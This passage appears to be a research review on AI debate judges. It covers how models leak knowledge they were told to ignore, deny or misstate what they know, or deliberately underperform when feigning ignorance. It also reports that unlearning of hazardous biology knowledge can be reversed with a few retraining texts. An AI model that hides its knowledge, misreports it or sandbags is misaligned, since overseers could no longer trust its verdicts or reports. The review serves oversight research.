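In another approach, the model that gives the answer doesn't decide what to ignore. This works well when the forbidden knowledge is in the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as game characters. In one scene, the character hears two mechanics say in Spanish where they have hidden a mirror, but the character doesn't understand Spanish. Each scene had a second version with a different object and place. Zhang measured how often a character named the object and place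 in its own scene, then subtracted how often it named those in the other version to correct for lucky guesses.

Eleven open-weight models used speech in a language the character did not know 67 percentage points more often than guessing would produce, and speech marked as inaudible 72 points more often. When asked, most of these models correctly said that the character could not understand or hear the speech. Five of six proprietary models stayed below 10 points, but they were asked only a direct question about what the speakers had said. Their result shows that they did not state the fact, but it is little evidence about whether they used it in subtler ways. The results also depended on prompt format. Changing only the layout of the scene description raised one open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, from 0 to 62 points.

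The reliable solution was to remove the hidden content before the model saw it and leave only what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." This reduced the leak in the open-weight models from 60.7 points to zero, averaged over hidden speech, actions and messages. The characters still used what they were allowed to know. When models did the filtering themselves, they often removed permitted information too.

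Debate researchers already remove content this way when they hide a story from the judge, as Khan and colleagues did. Knowledge from training can't be deleted from the prompt, because it isn't there. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a second model supervise the use of this knowledge. One model generates the simulated person's response, and the supervisor judges whether someone with that background could have known the facts or methods in it. If the supervisor estimates that 30% of such people would know a fact, it accepts the response 30% of the time and otherwise has the first model try again without that fact. Over many simulated people, about the right share would then appear to know it.

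Kang and colleagues say they are exploring this but report no results. Their experiments tested a simpler arrangement, in which the supervisor picks the most fitting of several candidate replies in a conversation. The filter would need good estimates of what people know. It would also have to consider related facts together, since a person who knows how warfarin works probably knows about other drugs too. Deciding about each fact separately would produce judges with unrealistic combinations of knowledge.

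A supervisor can object to a fact only if it appears in the response, and almost all of the written reasoning in the forecasting study appeared free of facts the model was supposed to ignore. A verdict for one debater with no reasoning would give the supervisor even less to examine.

### From these tests to a debate judge

None of these experiments was a debate, and no published study seems to have tested directly whether a debate judge can feign ignorance. Researchers do give judges instructions of this kind. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* includes a prompt that tells judges to rely on an assigned prior belief and the debate, and not on their general knowledge. This differs from feigning ignorance because it also gives the judge a belief, true or false, to start from. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) forbids its judge to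 introduce outside knowledge, but the judge could comply by using that knowledge without mentioning it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) lists as an open question how far a judge's prior beliefs affect its evaluations even when it is told to assess specific qualities of the arguments.

Applying the forecasting result to debate assumes that knowledge leaks in a similar way when the judge has arguments to read. The arguments could reduce the leak by giving the judge something else to rely on, but they could also make it worse. A forecasting model that knows the outcome has to find its own justification for a suspiciously good forecast. A judge that knows the answer can cite the honest debater's argument instead, and its verdict will look proper even if it relied on its own knowledge. Any gain that the experimenter attributes to the debate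 could then come partly from what the judge already knew.

The size of the leak may not carry over to other subjects either. It differed greatly between business and geopolitics, so an experimenter can't apply the 52% to medical exam questions or programming problems. In those subjects, the judge would have to suppress skills as well as facts. A model can avoid mentioning vitamin K, but it is hard to see how it could read Python without understanding it.

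The forecasting design could be adapted to settle much of this. A strong model, told to ignore what it knows, would judge debates about material from its training data and debates about comparable material written after its cutoff. Laypeople would judge both sets to show whether one is harder. If the model did better on the old material and the laypeople did not, its knowledge would be affecting its verdicts. Comparing its errors with the laypeople's would show whether it was still fooled by the same arguments.

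## How can one tell that a judge already knows the answer?

A correct verdict after a debate doesn't show whether the judge learned the answer from the debaters or already knew it. The two quickest checks, asking the judge and reading its reasoning, are both unreliable.

### Asking the judge and reading its reasoning

Models sometimes deny knowledge they have or claim knowledge they lack. In part of the persona study, the model had to say whether the persona knew the item, instead of being told that the persona had never heard of it. Personas meant to know little claimed to recognize 14.3% of the real items with favourable facts. Among the cases where the persona denied knowing the item, Lee and colleagues found that real items still scored 0.39 points above their invented twins when the question came before the rating, and 0.47 points above them when it came afterwards. During screening,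 models also claimed to recognize many of the invented names, which they could not have known.

Reading a judge's reasoning can prove that knowledge has leaked but can't rule it out. In the forecasting study by Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was supposed to use only knowledge from before January 2023. It put the chance that a new country would join NATO that year at 100%, and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the membership, which happened after the cutoff. But most of the reasoning in that study showed no forbidden facts, even though the knowledge affected the forecasts. Careless checking probably doesn't explain this, because human reviewers agreed with the automated check for forbidden facts 94% of the time on a sample of 36 answers.

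### What leakage does to a result

A simple model shows why this matters. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from an experiment. Suppose retained knowledge settles a share *L* of the judge's verdicts, always correctly, with or without a debate. On all other questions the judge is ignorant, and it gets a share *a* right without a debate and *b* with one. The experimenter then measures

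$$A_{\text{without}} = L + (1-L)\,a \qquad A_{\text{with}} = L + (1-L)\,b$$

and the measured gain from debate is the difference, (1 − *L*)(*b* − *a*). With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.7 and *L* = 0.45, accuracy rises from 72.5% to 83.5%. Debate appears to add 11 points, although it would add 20 for a judge that knew nothing.

The performance gap recovered can hide the problem or correct for it, depending on the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, leakage shrinks the gain and the remaining gap by the same factor, which cancels out:

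$$\frac{(1-L)(b-a)}{1-L-(1-L)\,a} = \frac{b-a}{1-a} = \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 40\%$$

The judge's knowledge also cancels out if the ceiling is the same judge's score with the full text, because the knowledge then raises the ceiling too. Khan and colleagues measured the ceiling this way. The knowledge does not cancel out if the ceiling comes from other judges, such as a group of people who have read the text and get 90% right.

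| Illustrative judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Gap recovered, ceiling 100% | Gap recovered, ceiling 90% from another judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 50.0% | 70.0% | 40% | 50% |
| Knows 45% of the answers | 72.5% | 83.5% | 40% | 63% |
| Knows 45%, but debate talks it out of a fifth of them | 72.5% | 74.5% | 7% | 11% |

With the borrowed ceiling, leakage makes debate look better than it is by this measure, though it makes the gain in points look smaller. At *L* = 0.8, the judge would score 90% before the debate began, and the ratio would be undefined.

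The last row drops the assumption that the judge keeps the correct answers it already has. If a persuasive debater makes the judge abandon a share *d* of them, accuracy after the debate is *L*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *L*)*b*. With these numbers, debate appears harmful once *d* exceeds about 24%, even though it would still raise an ignorant judge's accuracy by 20 points. This could partly explain results in which model judges lose accuracy after a debate.

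In practice, models probably remember the answers to well-known questions more often, so the questions they can't answer from memory may also be harder for the debaters. Even when the ratio stays at 40%, the smaller gain is harder to detect. In this example, an experimenter comparing separate sets of questions would need about 2.4 times as many questions to measure the gain with the same confidence.

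### Direct answering

Direct answering is the most common check. If an ignorant judge would score 50%, a score of 72.5% implies that *L* is 0.45.

But an ignorant judge may do better than 50%. When Khan and colleagues gave people only the question and two answers, they were right 60% of the time, probably because some answers sounded more plausible than others. This figure is rough because it comes from 480 judgments on only 24 questions. If *a* is 0.6 instead of 0.5, a score of 72.5% implies an *L* of about 0.31, and the 11-point gain corresponds to a true gain of 16 points. To interpret the baseline, an experimenter therefore needs to know how people without the knowledge would score.

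Direct answering is still a good way to find unsuitable datasets. Hiding a Wikipedia article from a model does little if the model has already learned what the article says. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues note that models probably know many more of the facts in the Wikipedia questions than of those in the QuALITY stories, and that the judge may not need the article.

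Experimenters who tell a strong model to feign ignorance should also test it on the questions without a debate, both with and without that instruction. Its score without the instruction shows how much knowledge it has to suppress. A score near 50% with the instruction shows only that it can appear ignorant when there is no debate to judge.

Even a model that scores 50% without any such instruction may remember more once the debate begins. A bare question about a character called Russell may not be enough for it to recall the story, but three sentences quoted word for word might be. To help detect this, experimenters can add a condition in which the judge sees quotations from other parts of the story that are irrelevant to the question. They can also give the model the first half of a passage and see whether it can supply the rest. A correct completion shows that the model has memorized the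 text, but a model that fails may still remember the plot.

### New and invented material

An experimenter can run the same protocol on published stories and on newly commissioned ones, which a model can't have memorized if they were written after its training ended. If the model does better on the published stories and people find both sets equally hard, the model is probably using what it learned in training. Khan and colleagues chose science fiction partly so that knowledge of the real world would not help. Most of their stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, which made it unlikely that their human judges had read them, but a story's age doesn't make it less likely that a model saw it in training.

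An old-versus-new comparison detects more than remembered answers. *SynthWorlds* (2025) built parallel collections of documents and tasks to separate what a model has stored from how well it reasons. Gaps in performance remained even when the model could retrieve documents or was given the relevant page. A judge may therefore also find familiar material easier to follow, and the comparison can't separate this effect from remembering the answer.

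Testing a judge on new material does not prevent it from using general knowledge. A model would answer a newly written question about warfarin and spinach using pharmacology it had already learned.

Questions about recent events are an easier source of new material, because the answers come from what actually happened. They also allow a more precise test than comparing old questions with new ones, since the experimenter can plot a judge's accuracy by date and look for a sudden drop at its training cutoff. Li and colleagues saw Brier scores worsen at the cutoff by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

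Few questions are suitable for this check. The most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs, which leaves the fewest events to ask about, and a comparison of several judges can use only events later than all of their cutoffs. The questions also need replacing whenever a new judge replaces an old one. Published cutoff dates can be wrong, and a judge with access to a search engine can look up events after its cutoff.

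### Matched real and invented items

Lee and colleagues' invented twins could also work in debates. An experimenter could take a finished debate about a real drug and replace only the drug's name with an invented one. A judge that knows neither drug should give the same verdict on both versions. If the judge model sides with the honest debater more often when the name is real, something about the name is influencing its verdict.

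This check needs no access to the model's internals. It also works when no verdict is objectively correct, as in debates about value judgments, where accuracy can't be compared. But the invented name has to be a fair match for the real one. Lee and colleagues could still tell real names from invented ones slightly too well by counting the fragments into which a model splits each name. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the result was 0.60 for one family of models and 0.65 for the other, and the target was below 0.60. They also used only one invented name per item, and they suggest using several because a single odd-sounding name could distort a comparison.

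The experimenter also has to look at different kinds of question separately, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as they nearly did for unfavourable items in the persona study. In a debate, knowledge of a drug could make the judge distrust an exaggerated claim about its benefits and also dismiss a true warning about a rare side effect.

### Swapping which side is true

Reversing the order of the answers, the usual remedy for position bias, can't reveal prior knowledge, because the same answer stays correct.

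To test for knowledge, the experimenter has to change the truth. If a story shows that Russell fears being lost and alone, an editor could rewrite the relevant passages so that he fears losing his mind. The debaters would read the new version and argue from it. A judge that remembers the original would now tend to pick the wrong answer. In the illustrative model, its accuracy would be

$$A_{\text{original}} = L + (1-L)\,b \qquad A_{\text{swapped}} = (1-L)\,b$$

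so the difference is *L* itself. With the earlier numbers, the judge would get 83.5% right on the original stories and 38.5% on the edited ones. The difference of 45 points is the share of verdicts that came from knowledge, and dividing 38.5 by the remaining 55% gives back the true 70%. Unlike direct answering, this doesn't require a guess about how an ignorant judge would do without a debate.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment with debates. In the closest test, *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models grade answers to factual questions, first against the original reference answer and then against a wrong one. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible one. The most common error was rejecting an answer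 that matched the wrong reference.

The researchers also tried wrong replacement answers that matched the judge's own beliefs. On the dataset where they report this test, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The models could evidently follow the instructions and failed mainly when the reference contradicted their beliefs. A more forceful instruction to use the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Reasoning helped a little when the replacements were plausible.

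GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, so newer models may be much better at following a false reference. But even a model that does this perfectly could rely on its own knowledge when judging a debate. A grader is told which answer to accept, while a debate judge gets two conflicting arguments and no instruction about which to believe.

Swapping the truth works best with fiction. For the spinach question, the debaters would need invented studies showing that vitamin K does not affect warfarin, and a judge who rejected them might be relying on general medical knowledge rather than memory of that question. Even in a story, edits can leave clues that support the original answer or make the new one less believable. Both problems lower accuracy on the edited version and make *L* look too large. Having people judge both versions would show how much of the difference comes from the editing.

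### A judge that acts too ignorant

A judge told to feign ignorance can also overdo it by recognizing the right answer and then picking the other one because a layperson "wouldn't know". On two-option questions, it could then score well below 50%. Scoring that low takes knowledge, because a judge who is guessing will be right about half the time.

A judge that doesn't know the answers could also plausibly score below 50%, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the hurried readers had answered correctly, and paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one. To find out whether a low-scoring judge knows the answers, an experimenter can compare it with people who don't know them, or check whether its errors fall mainly on questions that it answers correctly without the instruction.

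A judge that overacts its ignorance can make debate look better than it is. In the same illustration, a judge that deliberately gets 20% of the questions wrong and guesses on the rest scores 40% without a debate. If any honest argument then leads it to answer those 20% correctly, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% after the debate, so debate appears to add 36 points instead of 20. If it still deliberately gets them wrong after the debate, it scores 56%, and debate appears to add only 16 points.

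Existing measurements mostly show that models pretending to know less still answer too well. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), six models played Norwegian fifth-graders answering reading questions. Real pupils got 68.7% right and random guessing would have got 37.8%, but the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. The distribution of the models' scores was even further from the pupils' than the distribution from random guessing. Chance is still the wrong target, because a model that guessed at random would have seemed far more ignorant than the real pupils.

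Leakage and overacting can also cancel out. A judge that uses its knowledge on 20% of the questions, deliberately errs on another 20% and guesses on the rest will score 50%. It would pass the usual baseline check even though it knows at least 40% of the answers. Comparing each answer with the one it gives when not told to act ignorant may not expose it either, because the two effects also cancel in the overall rate of agreement. Repeating each question several times would help, since a judge's answers should vary when it is guessing and stay the same when it is using or hiding knowledge. Some judges repeat a guess because they prefer the first option, so the experimenter should also change the order of the answers between repetitions.

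## Can a judge be built that really lacks the knowledge?

An experimenter who does not want to rely on a judge pretending not to know the material can look for a model that never learned it, or try to remove the knowledge from a model that did. In the debate about warfarin and spinach, the judge must not know how vitamin K affects the drug, but must be able to learn this from a debater's explanation, or the debate could not help. Some methods that remove the knowledge also remove the ability to follow the explanation.

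Researchers developed most of these methods to stop people from misusing models, so their experiments often concern dangerous biology or computer security. They mostly measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which give only indirect evidence about how a model would judge a debate.

### Training a model to forget

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The experimenter supplies a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set of other text. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods, distinguishes methods that change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from those that intervene only while the model runs, for example by altering its input. Run-time methods preserve general ability but may hide the knowledge without changing how the model represents it.

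The simplest way to change the weights is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss on each token of a text:

$$\ell = -\ln p_\theta(\text{next token})$$

A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights in the opposite direction on the forget set, so the correct continuation becomes less and less likely. The loss has no upper limit, and a model trained this way for too long can lose its general abilities along with the unwanted facts. Gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set:

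$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

A larger α protects more of the model's other abilities, and an α of 0 gives plain gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2$$

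where $M_\theta(t)$ is the activation for token *t* in the model under training, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the activation in the original model, **u** is a fixed random direction and *c* sets its length. The first term pushes every token of a forbidden text towards the same meaningless point. The second keeps the activations for other texts where they were.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, describes an early version of this method whose target seems better suited to making a non-expert. It took the model's activations for "You are a novice at" a topic and subtracted those for "You are an expert at" it. Training then pushed the model's activations in the resulting direction on text about the topic. This resembles training the model to feign ignorance.

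With four options per question, guessing gives 25% accuracy. The method lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the computer security questions. Its score on MMLU, the general exam benchmark, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model lost much of its knowledge of the nearest subjects, introductory virology and computer security, while keeping most of its college biology and computer science.

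### Removed or only suppressed?

*The WMDP Benchmark* reported that simple classifiers could recover almost none of the lost answers from the model's activations, and took this as a sign that the method did more than mask them. Later in 2024, two audits reached a different conclusion.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly. For example, if a method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should not differ predictably from those of a model that had learned 1949 instead and then gone through the same unlearning.

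To test this, they made a model forget a set of facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They then retrained it on four-fifths of those facts and asked about the rest. The year of one event says almost nothing about the year of another, so any accuracy the model regains on the untaught facts must come from information still in its weights. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

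For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Retraining brought back most of the dates even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that the model's general accuracy fell to 25%.

Guessing raises the recovery rate. If the original model gets 80% of four-option questions right, a model that has lost the facts will still have a rate of about 31%. Deeb and Roger also taught a model randomly invented birthdays and then made it forget them. The recovery rate was below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, but it stayed high with RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so gradient difference and training on wrong answers may have come close to removing the knowledge. But the knowledge that a judge needs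 to lack nearly always comes from its original training.

The other audit, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), compared unlearning with training a model to refuse questions on the topic. The table also includes negative preference optimisation, a method related to gradient ascent but more stable.

| Accuracy of Zephyr-7B (%), from Łucki and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Hazardous biology after retraining on ten harmless texts | General exam questions |
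|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | – | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 57.1 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 29.5 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| Trained to refuse | 27.9 | 57.0 | 49.7 |

Ten texts without the missing facts were enough to restore most of the answers. By this measure, RMU hid the knowledge no better than refusal training, although RMU did less harm to the model's general knowledge.

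A debate judge doesn't have to meet the standard these audits set, because debaters can't retrain it. Suppressed knowledge would be harmless if it never affected a verdict. But an experimenter may well retrain the judge, for instance to give probabilities in a fixed format, and this could bring the knowledge back without her noticing. Text can also have an effect without any change to the weights. Łucki and colleagues found passages that raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9% when placed before a question. They had to search for these passages, so an ordinary speech is unlikely to have this effect, but a debater trained to win might come across something similar.

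### A judge that breaks down at a word

A more immediate problem is that an RMU model may be unable to read the debate. When Łucki and colleagues asked one how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about handwashing, misspelled "sanitizer", and then produced disconnected fragments. The words "viruses" and "pathogens" had the same effect.

In a question containing the word "virulence", the model's activations became very similar to one another for almost all tokens from the word's first syllable on, including ordinary words. Giving the model the beginning of a correct answer did not help it recover.

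In a debate, the honest side has to name the things it is explaining, so a judge like this would stop following the argument just when the useful information arrived. It would score near chance both before and after the debate, and the experimenter might conclude that debate doesn't help non-experts. Speaking order would also matter, because if the first speaker used a word that set off the disruption, the judge would read the opponent's whole reply in garbled form.

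None of this resembles a person who knows no virology, because such a person is still familiar with the word "virus" and can follow a sentence that contains it.

### Copying the model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a way to remove suppressed knowledge permanently. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle, which showed that its knowledge of Korean had survived even though it no longer appeared in its outputs.

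An experimenter can learn only so much by questioning a judge, because two models can give nearly the same answers even when only one of them lacks the knowledge.

A model that started from random weights and learned from the same outputs was about as slow to learn Korean as the oracle. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, seems to pass on only what those outputs show. In practice there is no oracle, so the researchers suppressed the knowledge in a model with an ordinary unlearning method and used that model as the teacher. The distilled models relearned the suppressed knowledge much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

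Distilling into a fresh model costs about as much as training one. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried starting from a damaged version of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise and β sets its scale. The weights are unchanged when α is 0, and nothing of the old model remains when α and β are both 1. At its strongest setting, this method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much computation, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels.

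One of their tests involved removing a skill, whereas most unlearning studies remove facts. The model had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. After the unlearning step, the best method left it with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, so it removed less of the targeted skill and did more damage to the rest.

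A judge that can add but not multiply would have a reasoning gap that is easy to work with, since a debater can explain multiplication as repeated addition. But the study measured how quickly models relearn when further training changes their weights, which doesn't show whether they could use an explanation they had only read. A student trained on the teacher's outputs may also inherit its faults, for example if the teacher produces fragments whenever the word "virus" appears.

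### Leaving the material out of training

The alternative is to keep the knowledge out from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text on hazardous biology.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of telltale terms, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents selected which of the rest to discard. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final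 phase.

The two-stage filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors and used 0.83% of the computation needed to train a model. Filtering can't change an existing model, so an experimenter has to train a new one from scratch. A judge without knowledge of medicine and another without knowledge of contract law would require two complete training runs.

Measuring the result was hard because a model could get 46% of the public biology questions right by choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format and somewhat better on the remaining multiple-choice questions, though still well below the unfiltered model. The researchers saw no net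 loss on subjects outside biology.

Unlike the unlearned models, the filtered ones also still lacked the knowledge after further training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase their hazardous knowledge at all, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that redirects a finished model's activations on forbidden text. Even 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the forbidden material did not bring the filtered models up to the unfiltered model's level. An experimenter could train such a model to act as a judge with little risk of introducing the knowledge, as long as the training data did not contain it.

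### Can a filtered model learn from what it reads?

In an experiment that bears directly on judging, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Models answered the questions once without help and once with the abstract.

The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, while models treated with circuit breaking often failed even with it. The filtered models' ability to use supplied text is a weakness for preventing misuse, because anyone who can find the dangerous text can give it to the model. But experimenters want this ability in a debate judge. The filtered model lacks the facts but can still take them in when they are presented, whereas the circuit-broken model has trouble using them from any source.

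Experimenters could sensibly screen any candidate judge by testing it with and without the relevant text. It should score near chance without the text, because a higher score means it already knows too much. It should score well with the text, because otherwise it can't benefit from an honest debater.

Passing both still wouldn't prove that a model can follow a debate. The instructions to Claude called for questions that would be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Every abstract contained the answer, and nobody argued against it. A debate judge reads two contradictory accounts, one of which is false. To reject the false one, she may have to notice that a quotation leaves out a condition or that a reply doesn't answer the objection, and copying the answer from a reliable passage requires neither.

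The models are also far from usable as judges. They had no training in following instructions, and O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they reached 50% on the public biology questions, which left them behind other open models of the same size. They would need further training before they could read three rounds of argument and deliver a verdict. If they then judged badly, the cause could be poor reading comprehension rather than a lack of biology knowledge.

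### Knowledge in parameters that can be deleted

Filters miss some documents, and the model learns from them what it was not supposed to know. Some researchers therefore train the model on everything but control where in the network it stores the unwanted knowledge. The developer reserves some parameters for the unwanted topic, lets text labelled as belonging to that topic change only those parameters, and disables them after training.

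Gradient routing, the earlier version of this idea, blocks part of the learning signal as it passes through some of the layers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduces selective gradient masking, which directly blocks updates to parameters outside the part of the model reserved for the unwanted knowledge. It reports that this method keeps the knowledge inside that part more effectively and does less harm to the model's remaining abilities.

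Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in biology, a biology article that the labellers missed also tends to update mainly those parameters rather than the others. This makes the method more tolerant of labelling errors than filtering is.

The researchers tested selective gradient masking by using it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and compared it with two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter left out only the articles classified as biology, and the strict one also left out medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Selective gradient masking balanced removing biology and keeping other knowledge better than either filter did.

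This method is also attractive for debate experiments because one training run produces both an informed judge and an ignorant one. The model knows biology until the developer disables the reserved parameters. The two judges would share the same training in every other subject, so they would be more closely matched than any two separate models.

The comparison with filters counted a higher loss on biology text as better removal. That is a poor guide to how the model would do as a judge, because the loss can be high either when the model lacks the facts or when its reading comprehension is damaged. Only a test that supplies the relevant text, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, would separate these two causes.

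### Training that ends too early

A model has no information about events after its training data ends, so an experimenter can get a judge that lacks the knowledge without training anything. Suppose the question is whether a company completed a merger, and the answer became public a month after the judge's cutoff. The debaters can read news reports from that month, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. This works like hiding a story from the judge, except that the judge can't have memorized the text.

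It is also the only one of these approaches that works with the strongest current models. These models can still read and follow an argument, so a poor verdict is less likely to come from damage to those abilities.

However, the judge lacks only the knowledge of what happened, and may know a great deal about the company, its industry and how often mergers fail. In the forecasting study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 forecast slightly better than someone who always says 50%, even on questions whose outcomes they could not have known. Some of that advantage may come from simple habits, such as answering "no" when most proposed events don't happen. But a judge that can predict the answer this way starts with an advantage over someone who has never followed business news.

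The judge may also reject true statements about events after its training cutoff. If a debater mentions a head of government who took office after that date, the judge may treat this as an error and discount the rest of the speech. Some model graders similarly rejected answers that contradicted their training.

A recent training cutoff can't produce a judge that is ignorant of medicine or law. A developer would have to train a model only on text from before the relevant discoveries. Text from before 1940, for example, would contain nothing about warfarin, which went on sale as a rat poison in 1948. The cutoff date would exclude everything later, so nobody would have to list forbidden terms.

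Keeping out later text would be difficult, though. A scanned edition of an old book may have a modern introduction, and a web page with an early date may include sentences added years later. Catalogue entries and editors' notes can also mention later events. An experimenter can check for contamination by asking the model about famous events after its supposed cutoff. If it can describe them, later text got in, but even if it can't, the training data may still contain less famous facts from after the cutoff.

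The other obstacle is that an earlier cutoff date leaves less text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens of mostly modern web text, and their models were still weak for their size. A model trained on much less will probably understand text less well, so it would reason worse as well as lack the knowledge the experimenter wanted to withhold.

An early cutoff date also removes much more than the answer. Randomised clinical trials became common only after the Second World War, so debaters would have to explain what such a trial is to a judge whose knowledge ends in 1940 before they could cite one. Most people today already have at least a rough idea of what these trials are.

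### What the judge can still work out

Removing a fact doesn't help much if the judge can reconstruct it. Deeb and Roger's strict definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess from other information, like the founding year of an organization. Few questions worth debating have answers like this. A model might lose every sentence that mentions warfarin and spinach together but retain the facts that green vegetables contain vitamin K, that vitamin K helps blood clot, and that warfarin prevents clotting. It could combine these facts to answer a question about warfarin and spinach before the debate began.

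The experimenter can also remove related facts, but debaters need the judge to know those facts in order to explain anything. The honest debater can't explain how vitamin K counteracts the drug to a judge who doesn't know what a blood clot is. Ideally, the judge would know the vocabulary without knowing the conclusion. That separation is hard to make even in subjects with clear names and established textbooks. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports damage to introductory virology knowledge, and *Beyond Data Filtering* required a choice between a weak and a strict filter.

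The removal of a skill is even harder to verify than the removal of facts. Deeb and Roger note that their test can't show whether a model has lost the ability to program, because it needs separate facts, some to retrain the model on and others to ask it about. Programming abilities are connected, so practising some improves the others. An experimenter would therefore have no comparable way to confirm that a method had removed them. This makes these techniques much better suited to creating a knowledge gap than a reasoning gap.

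### A missing topic does not make a layperson

People who have never studied virology still have beliefs about viruses, picked up from newspaper articles and relatives' warnings. Some of these beliefs are wrong, and a dishonest debater can use them. A filter that removes training documents containing technical terms may also remove much of the journalism and online discussion in which popular misconceptions appear. A judge trained on the remaining documents would then have fewer misconceptions for a debater to exploit.

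O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents to contain false information, then added these versions to the training data, hoping to make the models harder to retrain. The false documents didn't suppress the models' knowledge, and they often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better, and that errors introduced one document at a time didn't form a coherent belief. Giving a judge a layperson's misconceptions would probably run into the same problem.

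They also suggest why filtering fails for some purposes. It seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents, but work poorly for general tendencies such as producing toxic language. Human judges' habits, such as stopping a debate too early, are also general tendencies, and no list of terms would let a filter add or remove them.

Training a model to be an assistant creates a further difference. Kang and colleagues compared seven language models before and after this training, measuring how well each predicted what people wrote next in real conversations. A model initially predicted human replies about as well as its own, but after the training it predicted its own very well and human ones much less well. The researchers argue that before this training, a model reflects a mixture of all the people who wrote its data, while an assistant has a single, consistent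 voice.

As released, the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues may better reflect the variety of human writing, but they can't reliably follow a judge's instructions. Training them to do so would probably make them reflect that variety less. Even without that training, their verdicts might be quite unlike people's, because predicting what people write in a conversation is a different task from predicting whom they will believe.

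### Have debate experiments used such a judge?

The debate studies by Khan, Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues used ordinary models as judges, with no knowledge removed from their training or weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on questions but did not have them judge arguments.

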